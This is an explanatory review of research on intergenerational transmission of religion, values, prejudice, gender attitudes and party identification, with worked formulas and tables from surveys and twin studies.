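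### Retention over several generations

Small losses add up when each generation passes on only what it has kept. If a group has a retention rate of r, gains no converts, and has as many children per adult as everyone else, then after n generations the share of its original size that remains is:

remaining share = rⁿ

If each generation passed on its religion at the Hindu rate of 0.82, 55 percent of descendants would still hold it after three generations. The figure would be 19 percent at the Catholic rate of 0.57 and 13 percent at the British rate of about one half. As a rough check, six in ten children in Bengtson's families shared their parents' tradition, so 36 percent (0.6²) should share their grandparents'. Ziettlow's *Religion Runs in Family* gives the observed figure as almost four in ten.

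Most groups do gain some converts. If p is the group's share of the population and c is the share of outsiders who join, then:

- next generation's share = r × p + c × (1 − p)
- long-run share = c / (1 − r + c)

The long-run share is the level at which gains equal losses. The table applies the formula to Pew's data. All figures are percentages of American adults. The last column assumes that the rates never change and that people raise their children in their current religion.

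| Group | Grew up in it | Left | Joined | Belong now | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant | 46 | 13.7 | 7.6 | 40 | 32 |
| Catholic | 30.2 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 18.9 | 5 |
| Unaffiliated | 12.6 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 29.3 | 45 |

Protestants and the unaffiliated have similar retention rates, but the unaffiliated are growing and Protestants are shrinking because far more people raised outside each group become unaffiliated than become Protestant. Catholics retain a smaller share of their children and attract very few converts, so their long-run share of the population is close to what it would be with no converts.

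These rates change over time, so none of this is a forecast. In 2014 Pew found that 53 percent of people who grew up without a religion were still unaffiliated, compared with 73 percent in the latest survey. With the 2014 rate and the same inflow from people raised in a religion, the long-run unaffiliated share would be 33 percent instead of 45 percent.

Larger families can make up for children who leave. If both parents belong to the group and there are no converts, each couple needs 2/r children to keep the group's numbers steady, where r is the retention rate. That is 2.4 children at the Hindu rate and 3.5 at the Catholic rate. To hold its share of a growing population, a group's families must have 1/r times as many children as the average family, or 1.75 times as many in the Catholic case.

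Immigration can also replace people who leave a religion, and Crockett and Voas say it could slow religious decline in Britain. Many Catholics have immigrated to the United States, but the Catholic share of adults there still fell from 24 percent in 2007 to 19 percent in 2023–24.

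## Basic human values, moral views and prejudice

The Münster researchers found that charity and tolerance could outlast churchgoing. Such goals are too general to belong to one religion, and they are the subject of Schwartz's theory. He groups them into ten basic values, which Alfieri, Barni and colleagues (2014), in *Do Not Leave Your Values at Home*, define roughly as follows:

| Value | Goal | Group |
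|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |
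| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture and religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break social norms | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability for society, relationships and oneself | Conservation |

The values form a circle, so security also sits next to power. People can usually pursue neighbouring values together, as when a promotion brings both power and achievement. Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a woman who insists on thinking for herself will sometimes have to break with custom. A son who values excitement more than his father does will usually value security less, so a single disagreement can affect several of the ten scores.

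Alfieri and colleagues measured these values in 184 families in northern Italy, each with a mother, a father and a child aged 20 to 25 who still lived at home. Participants read descriptions of 40 people, such as one who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rated how similar each was to themselves on a scale from 1 to 6. Some people rate nearly every description as similar to themselves, so the researchers subtracted each person's average rating. The adjusted scores measure how much a person favours one value over the others.

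The two generations differed on all ten values. The young adults averaged −0.45 on tradition, compared with 0.06 for fathers and 0.17 for mothers, and they cared much more about pleasure and excitement. Their parents were about thirty years older, so the gap could be due to age or to when each generation was born. These differences in averages don't show whether traditional parents have children who are traditional for their age.

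### One value at a time

Researchers measure how closely children's values match their parents' by correlating the parent's and the child's scores on the same value across many families. In *Accounting for Parent–Child Value Congruence* (2008), the psychologists Ariel Knafo and Shalom Schwartz write that parents try hard to influence their children's values but have "quite limited" success. Agreement is usually high for religious values and lower for most others.

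Some results are close to zero. *Personal values and involvement in problem behaviors among Bahamian early adolescents* reports correlations between the values of parents and those of 309 boys and 338 girls, using the four groups of values in the table. No group of values in parents correlated significantly with the same group in their children. A correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be significant in samples of this size, so these correlations were presumably smaller. The few significant correlations, which ranged from −0.14 to 0.12, were between different groups of values. For example, girls whose parents cared more about conservation cared slightly less about self-enhancement. Children's priorities are still changing at this age, so the result may not hold for adults.

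Parents also seem to pass on some values better than others. *Parental Values and Children's Resilience* describes research on 98 East German students and their parents, in which self-transcendence was more stable between generations than self-enhancement. One possible reason is that parents openly praise kindness but rarely tell a child that they want power over others.

Poor measurement lowers some of these correlations more than others. In the Italian families, the tradition score had a reliability of 0.50 among the young adults and 0.60 among their mothers. Spearman's correction would divide an observed mother-child correlation by √(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.55, so a correlation of 0.20 would rise to 0.37. Most other scores had reliabilities above 0.70, so the same correlation would rise to no more than 0.29. Uncorrected correlations can therefore make tradition look harder to pass on than it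 is.

Barni and Knafo point out in *Value systems of fathers, mothers and adolescents* that most researchers assume parents and children mean the same thing by a value. If security means a steady job to a father and a stable climate to his daughter, their scores could match even though they value different things.

Comparisons between groups can also conflict with comparisons within families. In *Value socialization in families of Israeli-born and Soviet-born adolescents in Israel* (2001), Knafo and Schwartz compared immigrant families with families long settled in Israel. Immigrant parents sent less consistent messages about values, but their children were more willing to accept the values they perceived. Overall, immigrant adolescents resembled their parents about as much as other adolescents did.

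### Matching whole profiles

Researchers can also correlate a mother's scores on all ten values with her child's. This profile correlation is high when the two rank the values similarly. The parent-child correlations used so far instead compare parents' and children's scores on one value across many families.

Alfieri and colleagues found these average profile correlations:

- father and son = 0.28
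- mother and son = 0.34
- father and daughter = 0.43
- mother and daughter = 0.46
- father and mother = 0.69

Individual families varied widely around these averages. Among mothers and sons, profile correlations ranged from −0.75, where the son had nearly reversed his mother's priorities, to 0.89. Alfieri and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Meg Rohan and Mark Zanna, who found an average correlation of 0.54 between young adults and their parents.

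These figures look high next to the Bahamian ones, but much of the match between parents and children may not come from the family. Suppose a mother, her son and her daughter rate five values from 0 to 10, and we know the average rating in their society.

| Value | Society's average | Mother | Son | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 9 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Universalism | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
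| Security | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Achievement | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Power | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The mother's profile correlates at 0.85 with her son's, 0.98 with her daughter's and 0.95 with the society's average, so her profile is closer to the average than to her son's.

Subtracting the society's average from every rating removes the common ranking and leaves each person's departures from the average. The mother's scores become +1, −1, 0, −1 and +1, the son's −1, +2, 0, −2 and +1, and the daughter's +1, 0, −1, −1 and +1. The correlation between mother and son is now 0, so how she differs from other people doesn't help predict how he does. Between mother and daughter, it is still 0.75. Psychologists call the match between the original ratings overall similarity and the match between the departures unique similarity.

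A rough version of this comparison is possible for the Italian families, because Alfieri and colleagues published the average and spread of every score. For a mother and an unrelated young adult from their sample:

expected profile correlation ≈ 4.4 / √(15.1 × 10.0) = 0.36

The 4.4 is the sum of products for the profiles of the average mother and the average young adult, calculated as in the first section. The 15.1 and 10.0 are the squared distances of a typical mother's and a typical young adult's ten scores from that person's own mean. Real mothers matched their sons at 0.34 and their daughters at 0.46, so most of the resemblance between these mothers and their children would also appear between strangers. The estimate is approximate, partly because it treats sons and daughters alike.

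Barni, Alfieri and colleagues (2013), in *Overall and unique similarities between parents' values and adolescent or emerging adult children's values*, compared families of adolescents with families of young adults. Overall similarity between parents' and children's values was small for adolescents and significantly higher for young adults, but this difference disappeared when the researchers subtracted the common ranking of values. Young adults had apparently moved closer to the priorities of Italian society, which their parents already shared, without becoming more like their own parents in particular. The researchers did not follow the same children as they grew up, so the two age groups may have differed from the start.

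Whether to subtract the common ranking depends on the question. A child may learn mainly from its parents that kindness matters more than power, and subtracting the ranking removes that influence along with everything else the society shares. But the child would probably have learned much the same ranking from different parents in the same society. Unique similarity is therefore the better measure of how much it matters which parents a child has, while overall similarity is more relevant to whether the society as a whole keeps its priorities. Barni, Knafo and colleagues (2014) note in *Parent-Child Value Similarity Across and Within Cultures* that researchers have mostly studied the effect of the common ranking in one country at a time.

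### The values parents hold and the values they want for their children

Socialization values are the values that parents want their children to have. These can differ from the parents' own values. For example, a father who enjoys taking risks may still want his son to choose a safe career. Researchers measure socialization values by changing the question they ask parents. *Gender Prejudice Within the Family* gave parents the usual portraits and asked, "How would you want your child to respond to each item?"

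*The distance between the religious values of parents and those of children* (Luria, 2024) summarises earlier research that found only a moderate correlation between parents' own values and their socialization values, which are the values they want their children to hold. Parents may think their children will need different priorities in the society they will live in as adults. A child who rejects a parent's own values may therefore hold the values the parent wanted them to have.

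Studies are harder to compare because some measure parents' own values and others measure the values parents want their children to hold. Alfieri and colleagues compared young adults' values with their parents' own. Knafo and Schwartz's *Parenting and Adolescents' Accuracy in Perceiving Parental Values* (2003) asked the parents of 547 Israeli adolescents what values they wanted their children to hold, and asked the adolescents what they thought their parents wanted. A low match in Alfieri's Italian families could mean that parents never tried to pass on some of their own values, whereas a low match with the values parents want for their children means that something the parents wanted did not happen.

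Parents can fail to pass on their values because the child misunderstands what they want, or because the child understands but disagrees. In *Identity formation and parent-child value congruence in adolescence*, a study of 267 adolescents, Knafo and Schwartz (2004) found that understanding parents' values and accepting them need not go together. Adolescents who were exploring who they wanted to be, or had already done so, perceived their parents' values more accurately. Those with firm commitments were more willing to accept the values they perceived, even if they had made those commitments without much exploration.

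If children learn mainly by imitation, their parents' own values should predict theirs better than socialization values, which are the values parents want their children to hold. If deliberate teaching matters more, socialization values should predict better. A fair test would use both to predict the same child's values. Luria measured both in 142 Israeli families with a child aged 18 to 25, but examined the average gap between generations. Religious parents and their children differed in religious values even when both parents were Modern Orthodox, meaning they observed Jewish law strictly while taking part in modern society. An average gap doesn't show which kind of parental values predicts better, because the children of the most religious parents could still be the most religious of their generation.

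In research quoted by Luria, the American sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues found that mothers' values passed on only when children perceived them accurately, but fathers' values could pass on even when children were wrong about them. This counts against deliberate teaching as the whole explanation. Imitation, shared social class or shared genes might explain the finding.

### Work values

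Work values are what people look for in a job, such as good pay or interesting tasks. Thirty studies from 11 countries, with nearly 20,000 participants, show a moderate link between parents' and children's work values. Both mothers' and fathers' values predicted those of their children, but fathers and children were less alike when the children were older. The median age of the children was about 18, so these results mostly describe people who had not yet started a career.

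Cemalcilar, Jensen and Tosun, in *Gendered intergenerational transmission of work values?*, surveyed people aged 18 to 35 and their parents in Denmark, Germany, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The survey measured four work values, and parents' answers on each strongly predicted their children's in all four countries, so the link is unlikely to depend on one country's schools or labour market.

Kohn thought that work values help explain why social class passes from parents to children. In his 1969 book *Class and Conformity*, he argued that parents who make their own decisions at work come to value independence and teach their children to value it too. The children then look for jobs with similar freedom. Parents whose jobs reward obedience are more likely to stress obedience at home.

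Kohn never tested the last step, from the parents' jobs to their adult children's jobs. Burger, Mele and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work*, using data from a study that began in 1988 with 1,139 ninth graders in St. Paul, Minnesota. Parents described their own jobs and what they valued in work, and the children described their jobs at age 37 or 38. Parents with more freedom at work tended to have children who also had more, and the importance that both generations placed on the work itself accounted for part of the link.

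This is stronger evidence than a single survey, because the parents answered for themselves about twenty years before their children reported on their careers. Burger and colleagues also measured education separately, since other researchers have found that schooling predicts parents' values for their children better than occupation does. But the study cannot separate upbringing from genes, and 38 percent of the original students were missing by 2011.

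An earlier analysis of the same families found that parents' and children's work values were most alike when the children were in their late thirties. The decline in father-child similarity in the thirty studies may not conflict with this, because those studies covered mostly teenagers and young adults. People may drift away from their parents' view of work before they have much work experience, and return to it when they have jobs and families of their own.

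### Prejudice

Psychologists have debated since the 1950s whether children learn prejudice at home. Degner and Dalege (2013), in *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?*, combined the results of 131 studies with more than 45,000 parent-child pairs in a meta-analysis. They found a medium-sized average correlation between parents' and children's attitudes to other social groups, including stereotypes, feelings and behaviour. Psychologists usually take "medium-sized" to mean about 0.3. At that level, the formula from the section on politics puts parent and child on the same side of their generation's median in about 60 percent of families.

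The measured similarity between parents' and children's attitudes varied with whether parents reported their own views or children reported their parents' views, whether people answered in private, and how closely the parent's questions matched the child's. It also varied with the size and status of the family's own group.

Degner and Dalege traced an apparent change in similarity with the child's age to how closely the questions put to parents matched those put to children. The change may therefore reflect differences in the tests rather than in parents' influence. The sex of the parent or child made no significant difference, and parents and children were about as similar in their beliefs about other groups as in their feelings and behaviour towards them.

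In their meta-analysis, Degner and Dalege found that parents and children are similar in prejudice throughout childhood and adolescence, but cautioned against treating this as proof of parental influence. Families usually live among people whose views are similar to their own, and parents may pass on a broader outlook, such as authoritarianism, that makes prejudice more likely.

A newer meta-analysis, *Socialisation and ethnic majorities' attitudes towards ethnic minorities* (Simons, Jaspers and van Tubergen, 2025), combined 75 studies with 46,034 respondents. People's attitudes were more closely related to the norms of their peers than to those of their parents or teachers. They were also more closely related to the norms people thought others held than to the norms others actually held. Relying on perceived norms may exaggerate everyone's influence, because people tend to assume that others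 agree with them. If researchers relied on them more often for peers than for parents, the comparison would also overstate the influence of peers.

### Gender roles

Children might be expected to learn about the roles of men and women mainly from the parent of their own sex. Filler and Jennings, in *Familial Origins of Gender Role Attitudes*, tested this with 533 children from the 1997 round of the Michigan project, all of whom had two parents who answered for themselves. The children's average age was 23. The correlations were:

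| Question | Mother and daughter | Mother and son | Father and son | Father and daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal roles for women in business and government | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| The women's movement | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| The country has gone too far in pushing equal rights | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Mothers of young children should stay at home | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

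Mothers agreed more with their daughters than with their sons on every question, though not every difference was statistically significant. Fathers agreed about equally with sons and daughters. The high figures for Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, are probably due in good part to party loyalty.

Mothers and daughters seem to be unusually close on this subject. Their average correlation was 0.35 on the five questions in the table, compared with 0.21 on 13 other political attitudes. For fathers and sons, the averages were 0.27 and 0.25. Filler and Jennings suggest that this is because women share a group interest in questions such as equal rights. That would also explain why mothers and daughters were only slightly closer than other pairs on whether mothers should stay at home, which is more of a private family matter.

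Filler and Jennings then predicted children's attitudes from both parents' attitudes together, controlling for the parents' education, income, religious beliefs, division of housework and where they lived. Children's attitudes were still linked to those of the parent of the same sex. Each extra point in mothers' warmth towards the women's movement was associated with 0.32 points more warmth among daughters on average, compared with only 0.02 points for fathers and daughters. Class and neighbourhood are therefore unlikely to explain all of the resemblance between mothers and daughters.

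Children's agreement with their parents may not depend on knowing their parents' views well. In *Endorsement of gender stereotypes in gender diverse and cisgender adolescents*, parents' belief in gender stereotypes weakly predicted their children's, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23 (equivalent here to a correlation). Parents' actual answers predicted the adolescents' guesses about those answers no better, at 0.21.

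## What in a household strengthens or weakens transmission

If adolescents often misjudge what their parents believe about gender, some of the disagreement between generations may be misunderstanding rather than rejection. In *Accounting for the Child in the Transmission of Party Identification*, Ojeda and Hatemi (2015) separated these two possibilities for party identification. In their model, a child must first perceive the parent's party correctly and then adopt it. An ordinary parent-child correlation combines the two steps.

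### Perceiving and adopting

Ojeda and Hatemi used two American surveys in which parents reported their own party, and children reported their own party and what they thought their parents' was. The first, from 1988, covered 8,636 families, 98 percent of them white, and the children were about 34 on average. In the second, from 2006 and 2008, the children were about 25 and only mothers answered for the parents. For the shares below, the researchers classed everyone as Republican, Democrat or neither.

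| | Mothers, 1988 | Fathers, 1988 | Mothers, 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent-child pairs | 4,963 | 3,466 | 2,048 |
| Child perceives the parent's party correctly | 69.8% | 68.8% | 66.8% |
| Child adopts it, if perceived correctly | 66.6% | 66.7% | 73.1% |
| Child does both | 46.5% | 45.9% | 48.8% |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. For mothers in 1988:

0.698 × 0.666 = 0.465

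If every child had known the mother's party and the rate of adoption had stayed the same, transmission would have risen to 67 percent. If every child who knew it had adopted it, transmission would have risen to 70 percent. Misunderstanding and disagreement therefore reduced transmission by about the same amount.

Hatemi and Ojeda later examined 4,852 pairs from three surveys and again found that transmission succeeded less than half the time. According to PsyPost's *Most parents do not successfully transmit their political values to their children*, two of the surveys were the ones from the 2015 article and the third was the Michigan project, so this is only partly a new test.

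"Less than half" also understates parents' influence, because a Republican's son who supports neither party counts as a failure, just like one who becomes a Democrat. Finer categories would produce even more failures. But some of the successes would have happened without parental influence, because many children of Democrats would have become Democrats in any family.

About 61 percent of children who were wrong about their mother's party identified with the party they thought was hers. They may have been trying to follow her, or they may have chosen a party first and then assumed she shared it.

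A rough check of the model suggests that most of the resemblance between mothers' and children's parties could have come through the children's beliefs about their mothers' party. In 1988, the mother's party correlated at 0.70 with the child's belief about it, and this belief correlated at 0.51 with the child's own party. If mothers influenced children only through this belief, the mother's party and the child's should correlate at about 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.36. The actual correlation was 0.39. Ojeda and Hatemi's main analysis, which controlled for education, income and general political attitudes, supports this. A one-standard-deviation change in the child's belief about the mother's party was associated with a change of 15 percentage points in the chance that the child usually supported Democrats, compared with 1 point for the mother's actual party.

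Researchers have looked for household conditions that help with either step. In the studies described here, they observed families rather than randomly assigning parents to talk more or be warmer. The effect sizes below are therefore associations, though some are easier than others to explain as effects of the household.

### Political talk

Ojeda and Hatemi expected political talk at home to help children recognise a parent's party, but not to make them more willing to adopt it. In the later survey, the children recalled how often they had heard adults in their household talk about politics. About 22 percent said never and 48 percent said once in a while.

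The researchers measured the link between the mother's party and the child's belief about it with an odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no link and rises as the link gets stronger. Each step up the five-point scale of talk multiplied this odds ratio by 1.44, so the four steps from "never" to "extremely often" multiplied it by about 4.3 (1.44⁴). Talk made no significant difference to whether children adopted the party they believed their mother supported.

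This pattern is some evidence that talk has an effect of its own. Shared genes or social class could lead a mother and her son to vote alike, but they don't explain why he would be better at identifying her party but no more likely to adopt it. However, the evidence relies on the son's memory, and a son who knows his mother's party well may also remember more conversations about it.

Meeusen and Boonen (2022), in *Facilitators of intergenerational similarity in social and political attitudes*, compared several conditions in a 2013 survey of 1,943 Belgian families. Frequent political talk strengthened the resemblance between parents and adolescents, but political sophistication mattered less. This fits the idea that children mainly learn from talk where their parents stand. A child can learn this from a father who complains about the government at dinner, even if he knows little about its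 policies. Parents and adolescents resembled each other even when these conditions were poor, and Meeusen and Boonen suggest that children learn a good deal by watching what their parents do.

### Steady and strong views

Jennings and colleagues found that children were more likely to take on their parents' politics when the parents gave the same cues over the years. Ojeda and Hatemi write that in earlier research on party identification, clear and consistent cues increased transmission modestly.

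Part of this gain may come from measurement. A parent who gives different answers in different years may have changed her mind, or may have had no firm opinion and answered partly at random. Suppose the true correlation between parent and child is 0.50 and the child's answers contain no error. If the parents' answers have a reliability of 0.81, researchers would observe a correlation of 0.50 × √0.81 = 0.45. If the reliability is 0.49, they would observe 0.35. Steady parents would then seem more influential even if they had the same effect on their children as other parents.

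Talking about politics helps children recognise their parents' party. Hatemi and Ojeda found that strong parental views don't improve this recognition, but do make children more likely to want the same party. A mother who cares a great deal about her party but rarely mentions it may therefore have a daughter who wants to support the same party but doesn't know which one it is.

### Agreement between the parents

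Children receive a simpler message when both parents support the same party. Ojeda and Hatemi compared the two kinds of family in the 1988 survey:

| Correlation between | Parents agree: mother | Parents agree: father | Parents disagree: mother | Parents disagree: father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's party and child's party | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Parent's party and child's belief about it | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
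| Child's belief and child's own party | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Much of the large drop in the first row could occur simply because the parents' influences add together. Suppose each parent shifts the child by the same amount, b, for every step further right that parent stands. If the parents agree and both stand one step further right, the child shifts by 2b, compared with b if only the mother does. The link with the mother would therefore be weaker in divided families even if mixed messages didn't confuse children.

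The second row is better evidence that disagreement makes it harder for children to learn their parents' politics, because a father's vote should not by itself make the mother's party harder to recognise. Ojeda and Hatemi suggest that children in divided homes receive inconsistent information, or that their parents avoid politics because it causes arguments. A third possibility is that parents who disagree hold weaker views to begin with, which would make both parents' views harder to recognise.

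In the Belgian families, whether the parents agreed with each other mattered less than family discussion. The two results may differ because Meeusen and Boonen studied a range of social and political attitudes among adolescents, whereas Ojeda and Hatemi studied adults' choice between two parties. A child of one Republican and one Democrat cannot match both parents, but a child whose parents disagree somewhat about immigration can hold a view close to both.

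When parents support different parties, children tend to side with the parent they feel closer to. Jennings and Kenneth Langton reported this in 1969, according to Mitrea's *The Transmission of Ideology across Generations* (2020).

### Warmth and parenting style

Closeness also predicts religious resemblance, as the Longitudinal Study of Generations showed. For party, Ojeda and Hatemi scored parental support from 0 to 12 using three questions: how much parents listened to the child's worries, how well they understood the child, and whether they would lend a few hundred dollars. Each step toward the Democrats in the mother's perceived party multiplied the odds that the child was more Democratic by 1.5 at a support score of 0 and by 3.2 at a score of 12. Support made no difference to whether children perceived the party correctly, so a child who is close to his mother but wrong about her politics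 may adopt a party she opposes.

Psychologists often sort parents into four styles. Authoritative parents are warm but set clear rules and explain them, while authoritarian parents demand obedience and show little warmth. Permissive parents are warm but set few rules, and neglectful parents offer neither warmth nor rules. Mitrea describes a 2012 American study by Gregg Murray and Matthew Mulvaney in which authoritative mothers passed on their ideology more effectively than authoritarian or permissive ones. Murray and Mulvaney suggest that children who have been given some freedom come to see their parents' views as their own. The sample was only 161 mothers and their children, and the children were mostly white, female college students.

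Mitrea tested each element of parenting separately, using 5,836 parent-child pairs from Switzerland, Turkey and nine countries that were in the European Union at the time of the survey. The children were 18 to 35. Each child and one parent placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and Mitrea counted them as matching if they were no more than one point apart. The children also answered yes or no to statements about their upbringing, such as that a parent had comforted them when things went badly.

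| Parenting, as the child remembers it | Change in the odds of a match per extra point | A 50% chance of a match becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (0 to 3) | +33% | 57% |
| Support for independence (0 to 3) | +27% | 56% |
| Psychological control (0 to 2) | −12% | 47% |

Among children who reported the most warmth, 58 percent matched their parent to within one point on the 11-point scale, compared with 43 percent of those who reported the least. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between families. Some of the matches are due to chance. If parents and children picked positions at random, each equally often, 26 percent of pairs would match, and the real figure for unrelated people is probably higher because many choose the middle.

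Weiss (2023), in *Intergenerational transmission of left-right ideology*, analysed over 4,000 pairs from the same survey and measured the distance between parent and child instead of counting matches. Children who remembered more warmth and more support for their independence had views closer to their parents', while those who remembered more control had views further away. The links with warmth and independence were stronger for fathers than for mothers, but fathers' control made no significant difference. Weiss and Mitrea used the same families, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the result does not depend on one way of measuring resemblance.

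Weiss notes that these are correlations and cannot show causes. One of the two questions about control asks whether the parent "always tried to change how I felt or thought about things". A daughter may say yes because she disagrees with her father about politics, and the disagreement may lead her to remember him as colder than he was. Also, only 5,945 of the 20,008 young adults in the survey had a parent who took part. The young adults supplied their parents' contact details, and those on bad terms with their parents probably did so less often.

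The results also vary widely between countries. Each extra point of warmth raised the odds of a match by 135 percent in Denmark, but in Switzerland and the Czech Republic warmth went with fewer matches. Mitrea expected warmth to matter more, and control to do more harm, in individualist countries, because children in collectivist ones may take strictness as a sign of love. The correlations across countries were in the expected direction, at 0.35 for warmth, 0.43 for support for independence and −0.44 for control, but none was statistically significant, which with only 11 countries requires a correlation of about 0.60. Contrary to the theory, Italy and Turkey, both fairly collectivist, were also among the countries where control had the strongest negative link with resemblance.

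Children who fall out with their parents don't necessarily adopt the opposite politics. Mitrea cites a 1975 study of American students by Robert Kraut and Steven Lewis, which found that students in conflict with their parents tended to hold more left-wing views. Rebellious left-wing students from liberal homes had moved further left rather than becoming conservative. Kraut and Lewis attributed this to the unrest of the period, which let young people turn personal quarrels into political protest.

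### Divorce and the parent's sex

Divorce could weaken both steps, because a parent who moves out usually talks with the child less often and may become less close to them. Among Bengtson's families, shared religious tradition declined only slightly while divorce rose. This is weak evidence that divorce does little harm, because he compared two periods, and other changes between them could have offset the effect of divorce.

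Mothers and fathers seem to have about equal influence on general political position. Across the 11 countries in Mitrea's study, the correlation between parents' and children's left-right positions was 0.53 for fathers and 0.50 for mothers. In the 1988 American survey, the correlation for party was 0.37 for fathers and 0.39 for mothers. When American parents disagreed, children were somewhat closer to their mother than to their father (0.21 versus 0.09 in the table).

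The evidence that children follow the parent of their own sex is less consistent. Sons' positions correlated at 0.58 with their fathers' and 0.43 with their mothers' in Mitrea's data, but in Austria, Italy and Switzerland sons were closer to their mothers. Weiss found that same-sex pairs were closer overall, but mothers were no closer to daughters than to sons. Both parents took part in only 251 of the families, so Weiss mostly compared the mothers of some children with the fathers of others.

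### Can a political home push children away?

The evidence on talk suggests that parents who discuss politics often are more likely to pass on their own. Jennings and colleagues also found more transmission in highly political homes. But Dinas (2014), in *Why Does the Apple Fall Far from the Tree?*, used data from the same Michigan project to argue that this success is often temporary. Politically engaged parents tend to pass on both a party and an interest in politics. That interest later leads their children to follow campaigns, join groups and argue with people from other backgrounds, which can change their minds. Children from homes with little interest in politics are less likely to adopt their parents' party, but those who do encounter fewer reasons to abandon it.

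The two findings can both be true, because they concern different stages:

share who still agree = share who adopt × (1 − share who later leave)

Suppose 80 percent of children in political homes adopt their parents' party and 40 percent of those later leave it, while in other homes 50 percent adopt it and 20 percent of those leave. Then 48 percent of children from political homes (0.80 × 0.60) still share their parents' party, compared with 40 percent of children from other homes (0.50 × 0.80). Agreement is higher in political homes even though children who adopt the party there are twice as likely to leave it. With the other figures unchanged, agreement would be lower in political homes only if more than half of the children who adopted the party left it.

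Other evidence suggests that children from political homes often still resemble their parents more than other children do once they are adults. In Ojeda and Hatemi's later survey, children who had heard more political talk while growing up resembled their mothers more at an average age of 25 than those who had heard less. The Survey Center on American Life (2024) reports that American adults are most likely to share their parents' politics if they grew up in politically united and active families. Both results rely on people's memories of their childhood homes. They also don't show how many people had agreed with their parents as teenagers, so they can't rule out that children from political homes abandon their parents' views at a higher rate, as Dinas describes.

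Dinas found the same pattern in other data from the United States and Britain, so his finding is not limited to people who grew up in the turbulent 1960s. Hatemi and Ojeda's results on education are also consistent with it. More education did not help children recognise a parent's party, but it made them more likely to reject the party they believed their parent supported.

The Michigan project interviewed the same people repeatedly, so Dinas could observe who started out with their parents' party and later left it. This is better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't prove that political engagement made them leave. Young people who already doubted their parents' party may have become engaged in politics because of those doubts.

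Dinas (2013), in *Children with politically engaged parents*, concluded that a new political climate changes young people only if they take an active part in politics. On this view, researchers need to know which party parents support to predict which families will keep their politics, and how much those parents care about politics to predict where change will begin.

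## How much of the resemblance is due to genes, rearing and shared surroundings

The family surveys described so far cannot separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, because parents and children still share genes after controls for education or income. Researchers therefore study families with twins or adopted children, where shared genes and shared upbringing don't go together as they do in most families.

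### The classical twin method

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have essentially the same genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share about half of the genes that vary between people, like other full siblings. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins have more similar views than fraternal twins, the classical method attributes the extra similarity to genes.

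In the formulas below, rMZ is the correlation between identical (monozygotic) twins, rDZ is the correlation between fraternal (dizygotic) twins, h² is heritability and c² is the share of differences due to the shared environment:

- rMZ = h² + c²
- rDZ = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c² and leaves half of h², which gives:

- heritability = 2(rMZ − rDZ)
- shared environment = 2rDZ − rMZ
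- everything else = 1 − rMZ

"Everything else" includes experiences that only one twin had and any measurement error.

Psychologists have applied this method to two broad outlooks. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for order, obedience and established conventions, while social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups to rank above others. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, cite these correlations from a 2016 study of German twins, already corrected for measurement error:

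| | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarianism | 0.88 | 0.60 | 2(0.88 − 0.60) = 0.56 | 2 × 0.60 − 0.88 = 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Social dominance | 0.66 | 0.62 | 2(0.66 − 0.62) = 0.08 | 2 × 0.62 − 0.66 = 0.58 | 0.34 |

Genes would then account for more than half of the differences in authoritarianism but hardly any of those in social dominance. The result for social dominance is unusual. According to Kandler and his co-authors, estimates from other studies average about 0.30 for heritability and about 0.10 for the shared environment.

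Such estimates vary partly because the formula doubles the difference between two correlations, which doubles the error in that difference. If each twin correlation had a standard error of 0.05, the heritability estimate would have a standard error of 0.14, so an estimate of 0.08 would be compatible with a true value of zero or 0.30. Larger samples give more reliable estimates. In a combined analysis of about 12,000 twin pairs, genes accounted for 40 percent of the differences in political beliefs, the shared environment for 18 percent and everything else for 42 percent.

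### From twins to parents and children

A parent passes on half of their genes to each child. If partners were no more alike than strangers and the effects of genes added up, genes alone would produce a parent-child correlation of half the heritability. For authoritarianism, which has a heritability of 0.56, that correlation would be 0.28.

A large American survey allows a comparison of this figure with real families. Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues (2010), in *Not by Twins Alone*, analysed the answers of about 30,000 adult twins and their relatives, most of whom had filled in a questionnaire in 1986. The questionnaire listed 28 subjects in a word or two, such as "death penalty", and people marked whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The table gives correlations for female pairs. The last column is half the heritability calculated from the twin correlations, and the bottom row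 averages all 28 subjects.

| Subject | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Other sisters | Mother and daughter | Expected for mother and daughter from genes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
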